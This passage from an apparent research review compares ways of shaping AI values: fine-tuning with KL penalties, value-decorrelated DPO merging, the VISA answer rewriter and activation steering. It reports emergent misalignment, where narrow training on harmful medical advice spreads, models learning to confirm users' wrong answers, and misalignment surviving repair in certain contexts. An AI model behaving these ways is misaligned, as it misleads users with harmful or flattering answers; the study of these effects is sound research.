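In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested this limit with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They trained Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine. This setup gives a clear measure of whether training spills over, though it would be an odd goal for a product. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers with which to protect the model's other behaviour.

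Adding these examples to the training data slightly worsened the model's behaviour on broad questions. Giving them more weight improved that behaviour, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty on the same examples balanced the two better, as did DPO with good and bad answers to the same prompts. No method removed the trade-off completely.

The penalty probably works better because it uses more information. An example answer shows the model one acceptable next word at each point, and the model can memorise 300 such answers without behaving well elsewhere. The original model gives a probability for every possible next word, including the ones that should stay unlikely.

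The penalty's effect also depends on which prompts it covers. Vennemeyer and colleagues applied it to the prompts used to teach the task, where it opposes the change that training is meant to produce. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate prompts, which leaves the model free to change where change is intended. A developer training a model toward empathy could apply the penalty to programming questions and factual requests, but not to conversations about grief.

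In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the model always agreed. It became better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could otherwise have corrected, including some about capital cities and medicine.

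The researchers tried to prevent this with examples in which the model corrects a mistake about a capital city. Several methods helped, including the KL penalty. Gradient projection gave the best balance. It removes the part of each training update that lies along the gradient for the protective examples. The results varied widely over six runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

The subject of the protective examples also mattered. Only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors. This suggests that a developer who wants a kind model to keep correcting medical mistakes needs examples of kind medical corrections, and that general examples of honest answers may not be enough.

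Repairing a model after training can look more successful than it is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers came from a different subject. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a later study in which mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on it afterwards, and inoculation prompting could all leave misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts. Tests after a repair should therefore include prompts that resemble the original training data.

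### Combining several values

Training toward two values can make them conflict, for example if the update for harmlessness undoes part of the update for helpfulness. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this conflict by making the updates statistically independent.

They train one value at a time with DPO. From the second value onward, the objective includes a penalty for resembling the earlier updates:

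$$\theta_i = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_{\text{base}} + \theta;\, \mathcal{D}_i) + \alpha \sum_{j<i} \text{HSIC}(\theta, \theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the change in parameters for value $i$, $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the preference data for that value, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers aim to minimise the mutual information between updates, or how much one update reveals about another. Mutual information is hard to calculate for so many parameters, so they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) as a substitute. HSIC compares the pattern of similarities within one set of numbers with the pattern within another, and is close to zero when the two patterns are unrelated.

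Each value's update is then added to the base model with its own weight. Earlier merging methods usually make the weights sum to one, so two equally weighted updates are each applied at half strength. Xu and colleagues let each weight vary independently from 0 to 1, so both updates can be applied at full strength. They try many combinations and keep the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those for which no other combination does at least as well on every value and better on at least one.

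They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with two preference datasets, one covering helpfulness and harmlessness and the other helpfulness and safety. The baselines included DPO on one value, DPO on each value in turn, DPO with weighted losses, ordinary merging, and MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives. The new method gave the best trade-offs on both datasets. The table shows what each part of the method contributed. Its scores come from reward models and have no natural unit.

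| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Merging with neither addition | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Separate weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the independence penalty. With it in place, separate weights added only about 0.1 to each score. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 50 also made little difference, perhaps because the weakest setting already made the updates nearly independent.

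Independence may be the wrong goal for values that support each other. Xu and colleagues measure interference by multiplying the gradients of two values' losses, and treat a large result as a conflict. But if the result is large and positive, a step toward one value also helps the other; the values conflict only when it is negative. HSIC penalises both kinds of dependence, so it might remove an overlap between honesty and transparency that a developer would want to keep.

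The published tests also don't measure general ability, so they don't show whether the method reduces capability loss. The number of training runs grows in proportion to the number of values, but the number of comparisons between updates grows faster.

### Rewriting the answers of an unchanged model

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), short for value injection via shielded adaptation, leaves the main model unchanged. The main model writes an answer, and a second, smaller model rewrites it to express the chosen values.

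A translator first turns an instruction, such as a request for more emphasis on tradition, into a change in the scores for Schwartz's ten values. A detector scores the original answer, and adding the change to those scores gives a target profile. A rewriter then writes a new answer aimed at that profile.

The researchers trained the rewriter with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward has two parts:

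$$R = \big[\cos(v_{\text{new}}, v_{\text{target}}) + 1\big] + M_{\text{fact}}(y_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{new}})$$

$M_{\text{fact}}$ measures whether the old and new answers support the same statements. The cosine measures whether the new answer's value scores $v_{\text{new}}$ point in the same direction as the target. It ignores the size of the scores, so the reward controls the balance of values much better than their strength. For example, an answer with scores of 0.2 for security and 0.1 for benevolence gets the same value reward as one with 0.8 and 0.4.

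The table compares the trained rewriter with general models that the researchers prompted to do the same job. Higher is better in both columns.

| Rewriter | Content preserved | Match to target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 0.234 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3 4B after VISA training | 0.873 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 0.841 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.783 | 0.709 |
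| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.651 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple prompt | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.493 | 0.759 |

VISA preserved content best, but six of the nine prompted baselines matched the target values more closely. Training raised Qwen's content score by 0.64 and its value match by only about 0.03. A rewriter that returned the original answer unchanged would get full marks for content, so some of VISA's advantage might come from making lighter edits. Scoring the unedited answers against the same targets would show whether it does. The researchers trained VISA's rewriter with GRPO, which gave better results on both measures than SFT, DPO or SimPO.

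Freezing the main model protects its knowledge, but users read the rewriter's version, and the rewriter can introduce mistakes. A developer should run benchmark answers through the rewriter and check that the correct ones stay correct.

Chen and colleagues also used VISA for the opposite problem, in which training on mathematics changes a model's values. The method searches for a value profile, rewrites training data to fit it, and fine-tunes the main model on the result instead of keeping it frozen. In Qwen3 8B, ordinary SFT raised accuracy on MMLU's mathematics questions from 52.2% to 57.7%, with a value drift of 0.077. The VISA version reached 57.6% with a drift of 0.044, or 43% less.

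This comparison probably makes VISA look better than it is. The search rewarded candidates for high accuracy on MMLU mathematics and low value drift, the same two measures used in the comparison. Unless the search and the final test used different questions, VISA had an advantage that ordinary SFT lacked.

### Prompting or activation steering?

Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues compared 19 steering methods with prompts that a language model wrote for each target concept. However, none of the methods had a stronger effect than these prompts without also having larger side effects.

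The table gives selected results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The first three columns of figures show changes on two-point scales for English prompts. The last column shows the share of the overall effect that remained in four other languages.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Effect kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
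| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT (learned changes at four layers) | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| HyperSteer (a network generates the direction) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| DiffMean (difference between two averages) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt, and a developer who needs an effect that strong may accept the loss of relevance. The developer can also adjust steering strength numerically, which isn't possible with a prompt. Some weak steering slightly improved other scores. On MMLU, those gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction, so they seem to come from the particular concept and not from small disturbances in general.

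The DiffMean row is the most relevant to values, because Nie and colleagues built their steering directions the same way. Methods that learn a direction through training generally did better, so the weak effect of steering in Nie and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to their choice of method.

SteerScope's prompts instructed the model to mention the target concept even out of context, a task well suited to prompting. The ranking might differ for values, because a model can mention honesty without answering honestly. However, Arora and colleagues also found that a system prompt had a large effect on a trait in post-trained models' free writing.

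Prompts have side effects too, as Arora and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found, but a developer can correct a bad prompt in minutes.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, steered four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters toward twelve Chinese social values, such as harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. They wrote dilemmas with one action that upholds a value and one that violates it, then built steering directions from these pairs as DiffMean does. The method should limit side effects because it steers only the layers where activations for the two kinds of action differ most, and only when the current activations already point far enough in the value's direction.

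Steering raised agreement with the value-aligned actions by an average of 5.87 points across four models and four languages, on what appears to be a 100-point scale. Two of the 16 combinations, Mistral in Chinese and Llama in Russian, account for 40% of the total gain, and without them the average is 4.0. Qwen2.5 32B gained only 1.26 points. The researchers say that steering largely preserved general ability, which they tested on three MMLU tasks. They didn't compare steering with prompting, so an instruction to respect these values might have worked as well.

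### Does steering keep related values together?

Steering one value can move related ones because their directions in the model overlap. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied this structure in 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five moral foundations from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory groups care and fairness, which protect individuals, in one cluster and the other three, which hold groups together, in another.

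The researchers used short moral scenarios to find a direction in the models' activations for each moral foundation. The models separated the foundations in ways that agreed with human judgements, and adding a foundation's direction to the activations changed the models' moral responses predictably.

Let $v_c$ and $v_f$ be the directions for care and fairness, each of length 1. Steering toward care with strength $\alpha$ changes the activations $h$ to $h + \alpha v_c$, and their position along the fairness direction becomes

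$$v_f \cdot (h + \alpha v_c) = v_f \cdot h + \alpha\,(v_f \cdot v_c)$$

Suppose $v_f \cdot v_c$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 5. Steering toward care then moves the activations by 3 along the fairness direction. If the overlap between care and authority is −0.2, it also moves them by −1 along the authority direction. (These numbers are invented.)

Steering moves related values together in fixed proportions at the layer where it acts, whatever the prompt. The model's behaviour may not keep these proportions, because later layers transform the activations further. A developer could check by steering each value in turn and measuring all the others, as Liu and colleagues did for trained models. Making the steering directions independent, as in Multi-Value Alignment, would give finer control over each value but remove relationships between values that may be worth keeping.

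### One value for everyone, or a choice for each user?

Training makes sense for a value that should be the same for every user when a prompt is too weak, loses its effect in long conversations, or is easy for users to remove. To limit side effects, the developer can apply a KL penalty on prompts where the value shouldn't matter and include training examples of the cases most likely to go wrong.

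Training separately for each value profile is impractical when users choose their own values, because even three levels for each of Schwartz's ten values give 59,049 possible profiles. A prompt can describe any of them. Steering can also target any of them and lets users adjust the strength, but the developer needs access to the model's activations and has to check how the steering directions interact. Merging trained updates is an option for two or three values.

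VISA fits services where the content must stay fixed while its emphasis varies, such as public health advice for different communities. But every answer takes two rounds of generation, and the user has to wait for the first to finish.

Many products need some values that users can adjust and others that stay fixed. A health service might let patients choose how warm or formal its answers are, but not how accurate they are about drug doses. The developers could train the model to correct patients' dangerous mistakes and set the tone with a prompt. They could then test whether the model still corrects those mistakes in every available tone, because asking a model to be warm can make it less willing to disagree.
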